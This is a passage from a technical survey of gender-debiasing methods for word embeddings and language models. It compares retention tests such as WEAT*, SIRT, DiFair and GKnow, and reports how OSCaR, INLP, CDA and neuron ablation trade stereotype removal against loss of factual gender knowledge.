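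$$\text{WEAT*} = \frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

(Dev and colleagues print sums where this version has means, but their scores fit only the version with means, which Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *VERB*, also use.)

The score can't exceed 2, because the standard deviation is at least half the difference between the two means. Original GloVe vectors score about 1.85, near the maximum. Scores for random word sets average 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

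Like the WEAT effect sizes in the previous section, the WEAT* score stays the same if debiasing shrinks every word's association to a tenth of its original size. This is a drawback in a retention test, because the score measures how cleanly male and female words separate but not how far apart they are. A score of 1.2 after debiasing therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the gender information is left.

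### SIRT

The second test, the Sentence Inference Retention Test (SIRT), uses NLI. Dev and colleagues already had a set of about 1.9 million sentence pairs for measuring stereotypes, and the correct label for every pair was "neutral". For SIRT, they wrote pairs in which the subject's gender determines the correct label.

| Set | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older set | The doctor bought a bagel. | The woman bought a bagel. | neutral |
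| SIRT | The lady bought a bagel. | The woman bought a bagel. | entailment |
| SIRT | The lady bought a bagel. | The man bought a bagel. | contradiction |

A template generates the sentences from lists of subjects, 27 verbs and 184 objects. Grouping the verbs prevents sentences such as "The man ate a car". For entailment, the subject of the premise is one of 12 nouns (guy, father, grandfather, patriarch, king, gentleman and six feminine nouns), and the subject of the hypothesis is "man", "male", "woman" or "female". The order matters because "mother" entails "woman" but not the reverse. For contradiction, the order doesn't matter, and the template uses 16 gendered nouns. The entailment and contradiction sets each have about 47,000 sentence pairs.

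SIRT yields four scores. Net Entail is the average probability that the program gives to entailment over the entailment set $D$:

$$\text{Net Entail} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} P^{e}(D_i)$$

Fraction Entail is the share of pairs for which the program predicts entailment. Net Contradict and Fraction Contradict measure contradiction in the same way on the other set. If a program gives three pairs entailment probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and predicts entailment for only the first two, Net Entail is 0.6 and Fraction Entail is 0.67.

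### Rotation instead of removal

OSCaR starts from a gender direction, he − she, and an occupation direction, the first principal component of ten words, including "scientist", "nurse" and "banker". If the two directions aren't perpendicular, occupations carry gender information. OSCaR makes them perpendicular by rotating vectors within the plane that the two directions span. In a 300-dimensional vector, the other 298 dimensions stay unchanged.

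In the experiments, the occupation direction stays where it is and the gender direction turns. Other words turn by an amount that depends on their position in the plane. Suppose the gender direction is at 60° to the occupation direction, so it has to turn by 30°. A word at an angle $\varphi$ from the occupation direction, on the same side as the gender direction, turns by

$$\theta_x = \begin{cases} 30^\circ \times \dfrac{\varphi}{60^\circ} & \text{if } \varphi \le 60^\circ \\[2ex] 30^\circ \times \dfrac{180^\circ - \varphi}{120^\circ} & \text{if } \varphi > 60^\circ \end{cases}$$

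The angles below are invented, and the cosines refer only to the part of each vector that lies in the plane.

| Word | Angle before | Cosine with gender direction before | Angle after | Cosine with gender direction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he − she | 60° | 1.00 | 90° | 1.00 |
| doctor | 0° | 0.50 | 0° | 0.00 |
| barber | 30° | 0.87 | 45° | 0.71 |
| beard | 90° | 0.87 | 112.5° | 0.92 |

"Doctor" lies along the occupation direction and loses its gender information. "Beard" is far from that direction, so it rotates with the gender direction and keeps its masculine association, which rises slightly. Linear projection would have reduced the last column to zero for every word. OSCaR preserves the gender information in "beard" without a list of protected words. But an unpaired word that often occurs near occupations could lose more, perhaps "prostate", which appears in texts about doctors.

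OSCaR's rotation doesn't fully achieve its aim of making two concept directions orthogonal. Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization*, applied OSCaR to gender and pleasantness and then recomputed both directions from the new vectors. The dot product of the two directions, which should be zero, had risen from 0.029 to 0.128. OSCaR rotates vectors around the origin, although the relevant words may all lie far from it. Moving the centre of rotation to the middle of those words and repeating the procedure brought the dot product to zero.

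### Iterative nullspace projection

Dev and colleagues compare OSCaR with linear projection (the same operation on every word), hard debiasing and a method that removes many directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced this last method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). From the 150,000 most common words in a GloVe embedding, they labelled the 7,500 with the highest projection on he − she as male, the 7,500 with the lowest as female and another 7,500 near zero as neutral. They then repeated three steps 35 times:

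1. train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors
2. find the directions that the classifier uses
3. project all the vectors so that nothing remains along those directions.

Because the labels come from the embedding, the test can treat both "beard" and "nurse" as words whose gender the method should hide. Dev and colleagues' version exempts 1,425 gender-specific words.

INLP removes much more gender information than a single projection does. After INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy in telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%, and the clusters that *Lipstick on a Pig* had found after other methods almost disappeared. A small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries, still classified 85% of the words correctly.

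After debiasing, the correlation with human ratings on SimLex rose from 0.373 to 0.489, which Ravfogel and colleagues call surprising and don't explain. But first names lost much of their similarity to other names of the same gender. The nearest neighbours of "Robert" had been "Richard", "William" and "James", and after debiasing the nearest was "Pattinson". The nearest neighbours of "Sophia" changed from "Anna", "Lydia" and "Julia" to "Hagia", "Antipolis" and "Topkapi". Scores on a similarity test can therefore improve even when gendered words lose gender information.

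Some of the damage may be avoidable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on group averages prevents linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP do, and changes fewer nearest neighbours. However, INLP got better WEAT scores.

### What the methods kept

The table shows Dev and colleagues' results for GloVe. The WEAT column measures occupational stereotypes, so lower is better there. The last three columns give WEAT* scores with different words in $A$ and $B$: only "he" and "she", then 59 gendered words on each side, then about 700 first names on each side.

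| Method | WordSim-353 | WEAT, occupations | WEAT*, he and she | WEAT*, listed words | WEAT*, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.697 | 1.768 | 1.845 | 1.856 | 1.874 |
| linear projection | 0.693 | 0.618 | 0.385 | 1.207 | 1.389 |
| hard debiasing | 0.695 | 0.241 | 1.667 | 1.554 | 0.822 |
| INLP | 0.686 | 0.495 | 0.789 | 1.368 | 0.873 |
| OSCaR | 0.693 | 0.235 | 1.361 | 1.396 | 1.543 |

The similarity scores are within 0.011 of each other, while the WEAT* scores range from 0.385 to 1.667 after debiasing. Retention tests therefore detect differences that similarity tests miss. Linear projection scores 0.385 for "he" and "she", little more than one standard deviation above the average for random words, which makes sense because it removes exactly the he − she direction.

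OSCaR has the lowest occupational bias and keeps the most gender information in names. "Nurse" is in both its training words and the test words, although Dev and colleagues write that the two lists don't overlap. Hard debiasing keeps more gender information than OSCaR on the other two retention tests, perhaps partly because many of its protected words are also in the tests.

The NLI results for GloVe, in percent, show the trade-off more directly:

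| Method | Chose "neutral" correctly | Net Entail | Fraction Entail | Net Contradict | Fraction Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.6 | 89.5 | 96.7 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| linear projection | 39.7 | 81.0 | 86.5 | 71.5 | 71.3 |
| hard debiasing | 32.7 | 66.8 | 89.1 | 54.4 | 75.2 |
| INLP | 53.9 | 74.8 | 79.3 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| OSCaR | 41.4 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 74.7 | 75.9 |

INLP removes the most stereotypes by this measure and has the lowest Fraction scores. OSCaR beats linear projection in every column, so it seems to offer a better balance, though its lead over hard debiasing in the last column is only 0.7 points. Hard debiasing has much lower Net scores than Fraction scores, so the program still tends to choose the right label but with less confidence. Hard debiasing may have damaged the program's performance in general, since it also lost four points on ordinary NLI sentences.

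A retention score should be read alongside a bias score, because a method that changes nothing also retains all the gender information. When Dev and colleagues derived the gender direction from first names instead of "he" and "she", OSCaR's three WEAT* scores were 1.847, 1.857 and 1.875, each slightly above the original embedding's. Those scores are consistent with OSCaR either keeping all the legitimate gender information or hardly changing the gender in these words at all.

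### Names as a stand-in for words without a counterpart

The results for names come closest to showing what happens to "beard". Like "beard", "James" is statistically male and has no fixed feminine counterpart. Dev and colleagues chose names partly as a proxy for other statistically gendered words, which are too numerous to list in full.

Hard debiasing lowers the gender-information score from 1.856 to 1.554 on the listed words, but from 1.874 to 0.822 on names. The reported explanation is that the protected list contains only some names, and that the others can't be equalised because names don't come in pairs like "uncle" and "aunt". Hall Maudslay and colleagues did pair names, by frequency, but equalising two such names would also blend all the other information in their vectors.

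This can't be the whole explanation, because linear projection doesn't equalise anything and still scores 1.389 on names. Equalising other words probably makes things worse for names. It moves "brother" to $\nu + cg$ and "sister" to $\nu - cg$, where $g$ is the gender direction, $\nu$ is what the two words share and $c$ is a number. A neutralised name $n$ has no component along $g$, so

$$n\cdot(\nu + cg) = n\cdot\nu = n\cdot(\nu - cg)$$

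After equalising, the name is exactly as close to "brother" as to "sister". The equalised pairs in Dev and colleagues' supplement include brother–sister, son–daughter and his–her, which supply six of the 14 words in $X$ and $Y$, so these pairs add nothing to the difference between the two means. Linear projection keeps any differences between "brother" and "sister" outside $g$, so a name can still be closer to one of them.

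So the step that preserves gender in paired words helps erase it from words that have no pair and are not on the protected list, such as "bikini". "Beard" is on the list and keeps its component along $g$.

Whether names should keep their gender is less clear. A program that filters résumés could use "James" to favour men. Ravfogel and colleagues count associations between names and careers as bias, and Aboagye and colleagues add that people may not identify with the gender that their name suggests. A score of 0.822 may therefore be acceptable for names, but a similar loss for "prostate" would be harder to defend.

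Dev and colleagues argue from these results that dividing a whole vocabulary into words that should keep their gender and words that should lose it is laborious and ultimately impossible, because nobody can foresee every word with a meaningful gender component. The protected list that includes "beard" but not "mustache" supports their argument. OSCaR avoids the problem by having its users specify two concepts to separate instead of a list of words to protect.

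That question is easier to answer, but the answer settles less. OSCaR targets only the link between gender and occupations, so it may leave a stereotype about, say, women and gossip in place along with the masculinity of "beard". (Its effect does reach somewhat beyond occupations. The WEAT score for work and home fell from 0.535 to 0.170.)

### Why RoBERTa lost so little

Dev and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a contextual language model. They debiased only its input vectors, which don't yet depend on context, and then trained the whole model on NLI. Dev's dissertation, *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment*, contains an earlier version of the experiment. All figures are percentages of pairs labeled correctly.

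| Method | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction | Entailment, dissertation | Contradiction, dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.1 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 97.7 |
| linear projection | 41.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| hard debiasing | 35.6 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 87.1 | 82.8 |
| INLP | 44.0 | 97.1 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| OSCaR | 58.8 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 93.5 |

In the later version, INLP loses 1.3 points on each SIRT set and the other methods lose none. In the dissertation, however, hard debiasing loses 12 points on entailment and 15 on contradiction, which is a reason to doubt that contextual models are safe from the damage seen in GloVe.

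Another, simpler explanation for the small losses is that the model may have relearned during NLI training that a lady is a woman. RoBERTa's later layers were never debiased, and the training could change every part of the model, including the debiased vectors. The dissertation suggests that this training probably erased most of INLP's effect. It can't have erased all the effects of debiasing in the later version, since OSCaR raised the share of correct neutral answers from 32.1% to 58.8%.

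The results show that a contextual model can still use the gender of common nouns for people after debiasing and further training, but not that its debiased vectors kept that information or that the model would recover rarer facts equally well.

### Which words the tests contain

"Beard" and "bikini" never appear in SIRT, because its subjects are all nouns for people. Its objects include some gendered clothes, such as "blouse", "dress" and "tux". But both sentences in a pair have the same object, so a program can label "The lady bought a tux" and "The man bought a tux" correctly without knowing who usually wears one.

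Adding "beard" to the subjects wouldn't work well either. "The person with a beard bought a bagel" makes "The man bought a bagel" very likely but doesn't entail it, since some women have beards. SIRT has no label for a strong probability. (Even its own labels aren't always safe. "Girl" is one of the premise subjects, and a girl who bought a bagel may not be a woman.)

Each of the 59 words on either side of WEAT* has a counterpart on the other side. The supplement prints the two lists in matching order, from actor–actress to wizard–witch. "Pregnant", the example that opens the argument against projection, is in neither list and isn't a SIRT subject, so neither test measures the loss that motivated them.

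The male list in WEAT* includes "manager", "poet", "governor" and "mayor", paired with "manageress", "poetess", "matron" and "mayoress". Nine words on the male list are also occupations in the older NLI set, where the correct answer treats them as neutral. A debiasing method that makes "manager" equally close to "man" and "woman" therefore removes a stereotype by the NLI set's standard but can lose points on WEAT*.

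### Running WEAT* on words without a counterpart

WEAT* could nevertheless score unpaired words, although Dev and colleagues didn't try this extension. The top of the formula can be rearranged as

$$\text{mean}_{a\in A}\,r(a) - \text{mean}_{b\in B}\,r(b), \qquad r(w) = \text{mean}_{x\in X}\cos(w,x) - \text{mean}_{y\in Y}\cos(w,y)$$

Here $r(w)$ is how much closer a word $w$ is to the male words than to the female ones. Only $X$ and $Y$ need to be balanced, and they already consist of words like "man" and "woman", so "beard" can go into $A$ without a partner in $B$. Its facial-hair meaning should mostly cancel out, because "man" and "woman" both refer to people with faces.

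Words for bodies and words for dress should have separate scores, since researchers disagree more about clothes. The following values are invented.

| List | Word | $r$ before debiasing | $r$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies, male | beard | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Bodies, male | prostate | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Bodies, female | uterus | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Bodies, female | pregnant | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Dress, male | tuxedo | 0.12 | 0.03 |
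| Dress, male | necktie | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Dress, female | bikini | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| Dress, female | bra | −0.18 | −0.03 |

Both lists start with a difference of 0.30. The body words keep 0.26 of it, or 87%, and the dress words keep 0.06, or 20%. A single score for all eight words would fall from 0.30 to 0.16 and hide the contrast between the lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues treat clothes as neutral, so they would count both results as good, but Kumar and colleagues protect "bikini" and would count the second as a serious loss.

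These scores omit the division by the standard deviation so that a method that shrinks every association can't get a full score. A tester would also have to remove the test words from each method's protected list before debiasing. "Beard", "prostate" and "uterus" are on the list for hard debiasing, which would otherwise score well on them because it never changed their vectors.

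## Sentence tests that score gender knowledge and bias together

"Beard" couldn't be a clue in SIRT, because someone with a beard is very likely but not certain to be a man. Tests for language models can use such a clue, since a tester can leave the pronoun blank and compare the model's probabilities for "he" and "she".

Two datasets use gaps like this to measure both bias and gender knowledge. DiFair, from 2023, has a few sentences that depend on facts such as having a beard. GKnow, from 2026, has no such sentences, but experiments with it help explain why language models lose knowledge of factual gender along with stereotypes.

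### How DiFair scores a model

*DIFAIR* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) collects 2,506 English sentences, each with one gendered word missing. Wikipedia supplied 77% of them and Reddit the rest. In 984 sentences, another part of the sentence indicates the gender, as in "The lady made ___ Spurs debut". The other 1,522 contain no such clue. One of these is about an unnamed person who became an advisory editor of a journal in 1958.

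For each sentence, the tester looks up the model's probabilities for a list of paired words such as he–she and king–queen. The gap score is the difference between the most probable masculine word, $p^m$, and the most probable feminine word, $p^f$. A good model should have a large difference when there is a clue and none when there isn't. With $S$ for the sentences with a clue and $U$ for those without,

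$$\text{GSS} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}|p_n^m - p_n^f|, \qquad \text{GNS} = 1 - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{n\in U}|p_n^m - p_n^f|$$

GSS is the gender-specific score and GNS the gender-neutral score. Their harmonic mean is the gender invariance score:

$$\text{GIS} = \frac{2 \times \text{GSS} \times \text{GNS}}{\text{GSS} + \text{GNS}}$$

All three run from 0 to 1, and the published figures multiply them by 100. The language model BERT-base has a GSS of 58.02 and a GNS of 63.91. After counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), they are 34.05 and 86.44:

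$$\frac{2 \times 58.02 \times 63.91}{58.02 + 63.91} \approx 60.82, \qquad \frac{2 \times 34.05 \times 86.44}{34.05 + 86.44} \approx 48.85$$

The harmonic mean drops by 12 points, while an ordinary average would have barely changed, from 61.0 to 60.2. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so extra neutrality can't make up for lost gender knowledge.

A person who chose four words for each gap and gave them probabilities reached a GIS of 93.85. The best of the twelve language models, XLNet-large, reached 70.01.

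### What debiasing did to the scores

Besides CDA, Zakizadeh and colleagues tested four other methods:

- Dropout trains the model further while randomly switching off more of its units than usual.
- ADELE adds small modules to the model and trains them on gender-swapped text.
- Orthogonal projection, a later method by Kaneko and Bollegala, removes gender bias from the vectors inside the model.
- Auto-Debias searches for prompts on which the model treats the genders most differently, then trains it to treat them alike.

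| Model | Method | GIS | GSS | GNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | none | 60.82 | 58.02 | 63.91 |
| BERT-base | Dropout | 61.15 | 55.17 | 68.59 |
| BERT-base | orthogonal projection | 59.97 | 59.50 | 60.46 |
| BERT-base | CDA | 48.85 | 34.05 | 86.44 |
| BERT-base | ADELE | 48.08 | 34.32 | 80.21 |
| BERT-base | Auto-Debias | 24.16 | 13.91 | 91.80 |
| BERT-large | none | 61.61 | 64.83 | 58.70 |
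| BERT-large | Dropout | 32.40 | 19.70 | 91.09 |
| ALBERT-large | none | 58.51 | 43.19 | 90.71 |
| ALBERT-large | Dropout | 59.50 | 50.98 | 71.43 |

Auto-Debias gives BERT-base its highest gender-neutral score and by far its lowest GIS. A tester using only the 1,522 sentences that contain no clue would have picked it as the best method.

Dropout is the only method that raised any model's GIS. It did so for three of the four models that Zakizadeh and colleagues tried it on, but the result for ALBERT-large shows that a higher GIS doesn't always mean debiasing has worked. Dropout made that model more gendered in both kinds of sentence, and its GIS rose because the gain in GSS outweighed a 19-point loss in neutrality.

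### Why a weaker model can look fairer

DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. Earlier research had credited this kind of training with reducing bias, and DistilBERT's GNS is 93.33, compared with 63.66 for BERT-base. But its GSS is only 29.67, about half of BERT-base's.

Zakizadeh and colleagues suspect that DistilBERT is simply worse at predicting missing words. In sentences with a clue, its most probable word was gendered 58% of the time, whether or not the gender was right, compared with 80% for BERT-base. ALBERT-base, which has the highest GNS of all the models, had no gendered word among its ten most probable words in about 10% of sentences.

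Suppose one model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.20, while a weaker model gives them 0.06 and 0.02 and spreads the rest over unsuitable words. In both models, "he" is three times as likely as "she". But the difference between the two probabilities is 0.40 in the first model and 0.04 in the second, so on this sentence the weaker model scores 0.96 for neutrality and the better one scores 0.60.

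The debiased models have a different problem. After CDA, BERT-base was less confident about the gender, but it still put a gendered word first in 71% of the sentences with a clue, so it had mostly kept the ability to fill the gap with a suitable kind of word.

### Does a lower score mean lost knowledge?

The formula for GSS ignores the direction of the difference. A model that completes "The lady made ___ Spurs debut" with "his" at 80% and "her" at 10% gets the same score as a model with those figures reversed. A model that tends to prefer one gender therefore also gains points on sentences with a clue, even if it does not use the clue.

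BERT-base's average difference is 36.09 points without a clue and 58.02 with one, so the clue adds 21.93 points. After CDA, the differences are 13.56 and 34.05, so the clue adds 20.49. By this measure, the clue has nearly as much effect as before, and CDA mainly reduced the preference BERT-base shows without a clue.

The subtraction is rough because a bias toward men, for example, widens the difference in sentences about men but narrows it in sentences about women. It still casts doubt on the first impression from the fall in GSS, that CDA destroyed over 40% of BERT-base's gender knowledge. A score based only on the probability of the correct gender would show whether it did.

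### The 70 sentences about biological facts

Zakizadeh and colleagues sort the sentences with a clue by the kind of clue:

| Clue | Sentences |
|---|---|
| name | 338 |
| historical or other context | 220 |
| noun for a person, such as "lady" | 182 |
| pronoun | 174 |
| biological fact | 70 |

The 70 biological sentences make up 7% of the sentences with a clue and less than 3% of the dataset. The three printed examples are about breast cancer, giving birth and a beard. The paper doesn't break the 70 down further, so it gives no count for "beard" or "pregnant". Zakizadeh, Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023) left the detailed labels out of *DiFair Benchmark*, the public repository for the data, because they were concerned about misuse. Anyone who wants to study the biological sentences separately has to request the original data or pick them out by hand.

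The beard example is "She marries ___, who has a beard and is deeply religious." It has an advantage over SemBias and gender swapping because it needs no feminine counterpart for "beard". But a model could fill the blank correctly without associating beards with men, since in most sentences about a woman marrying someone, she marries a man. Replacing "a beard" with "a car" would show how much "beard" contributes.

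The paper does report a separate score for the biological sentences. The table gives the average difference in points before and after CDA, by kind of clue. (The figures come from the detailed results, which differ slightly from the main comparison for some models.)

| Model | No clue | Pronoun | Noun for a person | Name | Biological fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 36.3 → 13.6 | 62.7 → 50.8 | 53.8 → 27.2 | 54.5 → 31.1 | 54.0 → 30.9 |
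| BERT-large | 41.6 → 15.4 | 70.2 → 61.6 | 61.2 → 46.2 | 62.4 → 38.3 | 60.8 → 31.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 26.5 → 17.4 | 63.3 → 44.1 | 52.6 → 32.0 | 58.7 → 29.2 | 47.0 → 25.9 |
| ALBERT-large | 9.0 → 6.9 | 51.0 → 44.3 | 42.3 → 18.9 | 43.2 → 27.0 | 20.5 → 12.0 |

In all four models, pronoun clues keep the most of the difference after CDA, between 70% and 88%. Biological facts keep between 51% and 58%. This is roughly what we would expect from the word counts in swapped text. If "he" and "his" occur together in the original, "she" and "her" occur together in the copy, so the link between pronouns remains. "Gave birth" isn't swapped, but the pronoun next to it is, so the phrase occurs with both "she" and "he".

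Nouns for people don't fit this explanation. They have counterparts and change along with the pronouns, yet in BERT-base and ALBERT-large they lost more than the biological facts did. The models' preference when a sentence has no clue also complicates the comparison. In BERT-base, a biological fact adds 17.6 points to the difference before CDA and 17.3 after, while in RoBERTa-base it adds 20.5 before and 8.5 after.

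These figures come from 70 sentences and include no information about direction, so they can't show what happened to "beard". But they are the closest thing to a published before-and-after score for words like it in language models.

A loss of biological knowledge would barely lower the overall GIS. If BERT-base no longer showed a difference in any of the 70 sentences and everything else stayed the same, its GSS would fall from 57.95 to 54.11 and its GIS from 60.67 to 58.50. CDA lowers the GIS by more than five times as much.

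### The grid of prompts in GKnow

DiFair suits models like BERT, which fill a gap using the words on both sides of it. Most current language models instead predict the next word from the words before it, so Veloso and Schütze wrote GKnow's prompts to stop just before the word of interest.

They distinguish five kinds of gendered expression: pronouns, explicit gender words such as "female", first names, nouns that are gendered by definition, and stereotyped nouns or descriptions. Each prompt uses one kind to elicit another, which gives 20 combinations. They call a prompt stereotyped if either side contains a stereotype, and factual otherwise, so eight combinations are stereotyped and twelve are factual.

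| Word to predict | Factual prompt | Stereotyped prompt |
|---|---|---|
| pronoun | The sister is nice, isn't (she) | The nurse is nice, isn't (she) |
| gender word | Mary identifies as (female) | The nurse identifies as (female) |
| first name | The woman is called (Mary) | The nurse's name is (Mary) |
| gendered noun | She is a (mother) | The nurse is a (mother) |
| stereotyped noun | – | The sister is a (nurse) |

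The full dataset has 91,490 prompts, of which Veloso and Schütze used 6,992. They ran their main analyses on the prompts whose answers are pronouns or gender words. The other answers are too improbable to analyze, since a woman could have any of many names and a model assigns "Mary" a probability well under 1%.

The matching rows make it possible to compare like with like, since "sister" and "nurse" appear in identical sentences.

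### Circuits for facts and for stereotypes

A language model is a network of many small components arranged in layers, and each component passes numbers to later ones. A circuit is a part of this network that can do a particular task nearly as well as the whole model. If stereotypes and facts about gender used separate circuits, a debiasing method could damage one without affecting the other.

To find a circuit, Veloso and Schütze pair each prompt with a version about the opposite gender. For every connection between two components, they estimate how much the model's answer would change if the connection carried the values from the other version. They add the connections with the largest effects to the circuit, 10,000 at a time, until it recovers at least 80% of the model's performance on the task. Ten thousand connections are under 1% of the total in the two models they studied, Llama-3.1-8B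 and OLMo-7B.

They measure the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections that both contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. Identical circuits score 1.

| Circuits compared | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| predicting a pronoun: gendered nouns and stereotyped words | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| predicting a pronoun: gendered nouns and names | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| predicting a gender word: gendered nouns and stereotyped words | 0.42 | 0.39 |
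| predicting a gender word: gendered nouns and names | 0.17 | 0.31 |

Names and gendered nouns both count as factual, but in three of the four comparisons, the circuit for words like "sister" has more in common with the circuit for "nurse" than with the circuit for "Mary".

Each circuit can also replace the other, though less well in one direction. In Llama, the circuit for predicting a pronoun after "nurse" recovers 87% of the model's performance on prompts with "sister", compared with 88% for the circuit found for "sister". On prompts with "nurse", the "sister" circuit recovers 75%, compared with 89% for the "nurse" circuit.

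This is good evidence of entanglement, although some of the overlap may have little to do with gender. Every prompt of this form requires the model to find the subject and produce a pronoun, and "the sister" and "the nurse" share a grammatical form that "Mary" doesn't. A circuit for a question about the same nouns that doesn't involve gender would show how much overlap to expect from grammar alone, but GKnow has no such prompts.

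### Switching off neurons

Neurons are units inside the components, and each produces one number, its activation. Ablating a neuron means setting its activation to zero, which removes its contribution to the answer. Other researchers had proposed this as a way to debias a model that takes little compute, since it needs no retraining.

To choose the neurons, Veloso and Schütze estimated how much each one contributes to the expected answer. With $a$ for a neuron's normal activation and $P$ for the probability of the answer, the estimate is

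$$\text{contribution} = \frac{a}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\left(\frac{k}{20}\,a\right)$$

To measure each neuron's contribution, the researchers raised its activation from zero to its normal level in 20 steps, measured how steeply the probability was rising at each step, and multiplied the average slope by the activation. They selected the neurons that contributed most on stereotyped prompts such as "The nurse identifies as", because someone who wanted to remove stereotypes would select those. They then switched off the top 10 or 50 and ran all the test prompts again.

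The table gives the average probability of three answers in percent: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person").

| Model | Neurons off | Stereotyped: expected | opposite | neutral | Factual: expected | opposite | neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0 | 67.66 | 28.90 | 3.43 | 91.49 | 7.17 | 1.33 |
| Llama | 10 | 63.59 | 26.38 | 10.03 | 90.12 | 7.92 | 1.96 |
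| Llama | 50 | 47.03 | 23.81 | 29.16 | 79.86 | 12.38 | 7.77 |
| OLMo | 0 | 63.66 | 26.62 | 9.72 | 90.07 | 7.95 | 1.98 |
| OLMo | 10 | 56.29 | 29.15 | 14.55 | 85.52 | 11.37 | 3.12 |
| OLMo | 50 | 56.26 | 31.11 | 12.63 | 82.80 | 13.49 | 3.71 |

With 50 neurons turned off, the stereotyped answer fell 20.6 points in Llama and the factual answer fell 11.6. In OLMo, they fell by about the same amount, 7.4 and 7.3 points. Before the neurons were turned off, Llama chose the correct answer to every factual prompt. Afterwards it got about one in ten wrong, with the errors split about evenly between the opposite gender and the neutral word.

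Ablation changed the balance between the two genders less on stereotyped prompts than on factual ones. In Llama, the stereotyped gender was on average 2.3 times as probable as the opposite one before ablation and 2.0 times as probable with 50 neurons ablated. Most of the lost probability went to "they" and "person". On factual prompts, the correct gender went from 12.8 times as probable as the wrong one to 6.5 times. OLMo shows the same pattern, with the ratio falling from 2.4 to 1.8 on stereotyped prompts and from 11.3 to 6.1 on factual ones.

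A shift to "they" is a reasonable outcome for "nurse", so the ablation did something useful. But it weakened the preference for the correct gender of "sister" at least as much as the preference for the stereotyped gender of "nurse".

Two control experiments strengthen the case for entanglement. Switching off 50 random neurons in Llama changed no average by more than 0.02 points, so damaging an arbitrary part of the network doesn't explain the losses. Veloso and Schütze also switched off 50 neurons that were important for stereotyped prompts but not for factual ones. The stereotyped answer went up slightly, from 67.66% to 67.96%, so the neurons that mattered for stereotypes were the ones that also mattered for facts.

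For example, one neuron in OLMo's last layer raises the probability of words such as "spokesman" and "handsome" and lowers that of "she", "her" and "woman", or does the reverse. It is among the most important neurons for predicting a pronoun after names, gendered nouns and stereotyped words alike.

### What a test of bias alone would have reported

Judged only on the stereotyped prompts, ablation appears to work, because the stereotyped answer becomes less probable in both models. Results on StereoSet, an older and much-criticised test, also suggest that it works. Each StereoSet item has a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless ending. With 50 neurons switched off, Llama preferred the stereotyped ending in 60.6% of items, down from 65.4%, and OLMo in 62.5%, down from 68.3%. Both models chose the meaningless ending only two or three percentage points more often.

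Veloso and Schütze also used the DiFair sentences whose gap is at the end, 63 without a clue and 49 with one. In Llama, the average difference between the genders fell by about two thirds in both sets, from 6.48 to 2.23 points without a clue and from 45.57 to 15.30 with one. Someone who tested only the sentences without a clue would see little bias left and miss the similar drop in the sentences with one.

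They don't combine these numbers into a GIS, but the formula gives 61.3 before and 26.5 after for Llama, and 62.9 and 41.8 for OLMo. Both drops are far larger than those on GKnow's own factual prompts, partly because GIS depends on the size of the difference. A model's score falls if it gives "she" a lower probability after "sister", even if "she" is still more likely than "he".

### Removing the stereotype and keeping the fact

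Some researchers have tried to separate the two kinds of gender information before removing anything. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, measured how much a noun changes the balance between "he" and "she" in a gap:

$$\text{RGP}(w) = \log\frac{P(\text{he}\mid w)}{P(\text{she}\mid w)} - \log\frac{P(\text{he}\mid \text{no noun})}{P(\text{she}\mid \text{no noun})}$$

RGP stands for relative gender preference. The second term comes from the same sentence with the noun blanked out as well, and subtracting it removes any general preference for "he". GSS has no such correction. A value of 0 means the noun makes no difference. Averaged over three models, "nurse" scored −1.84 and "carpenter" 0.87.

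They then trained a probe, a small add-on that re-expresses the model's internal vectors in new coordinates. It identifies which coordinates reflect the stereotype of a noun such as "nurse" and which reflect the gender of a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence. The stereotypes occupied only 18 to 80 coordinates, out of 256 to 1,024. One version of the method erases all the stereotype coordinates. The other keeps those that matter more for the pronoun's gender than for the stereotype.

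The table gives the average squared RGP for 26 nouns that are gendered by definition and 104 neutral nouns, mostly professions. A high value is good for the gendered nouns, and a low value is good for the neutral ones.

| Model | Coordinates erased | Gendered nouns | Neutral nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | none | 6.177 | 0.504 |
| BERT-base | all stereotype coordinates | 2.213 | 0.102 |
| BERT-base | all but the factual ones | 2.965 | 0.145 |
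| ELECTRA | none | 1.360 | 0.367 |
| ELECTRA | all stereotype coordinates | 0.048 | 0.073 |
| ELECTRA | all but the factual ones | 0.488 | 0.101 |
| BERT-large | none | 1.363 | 0.099 |
| BERT-large | all stereotype coordinates | 0.061 | 0.033 |
| BERT-large | all but the factual ones | 0.292 | 0.010 |

(These are the results for erasing coordinates in the top two layers of BERT-base and ELECTRA and the top four of BERT-large.)

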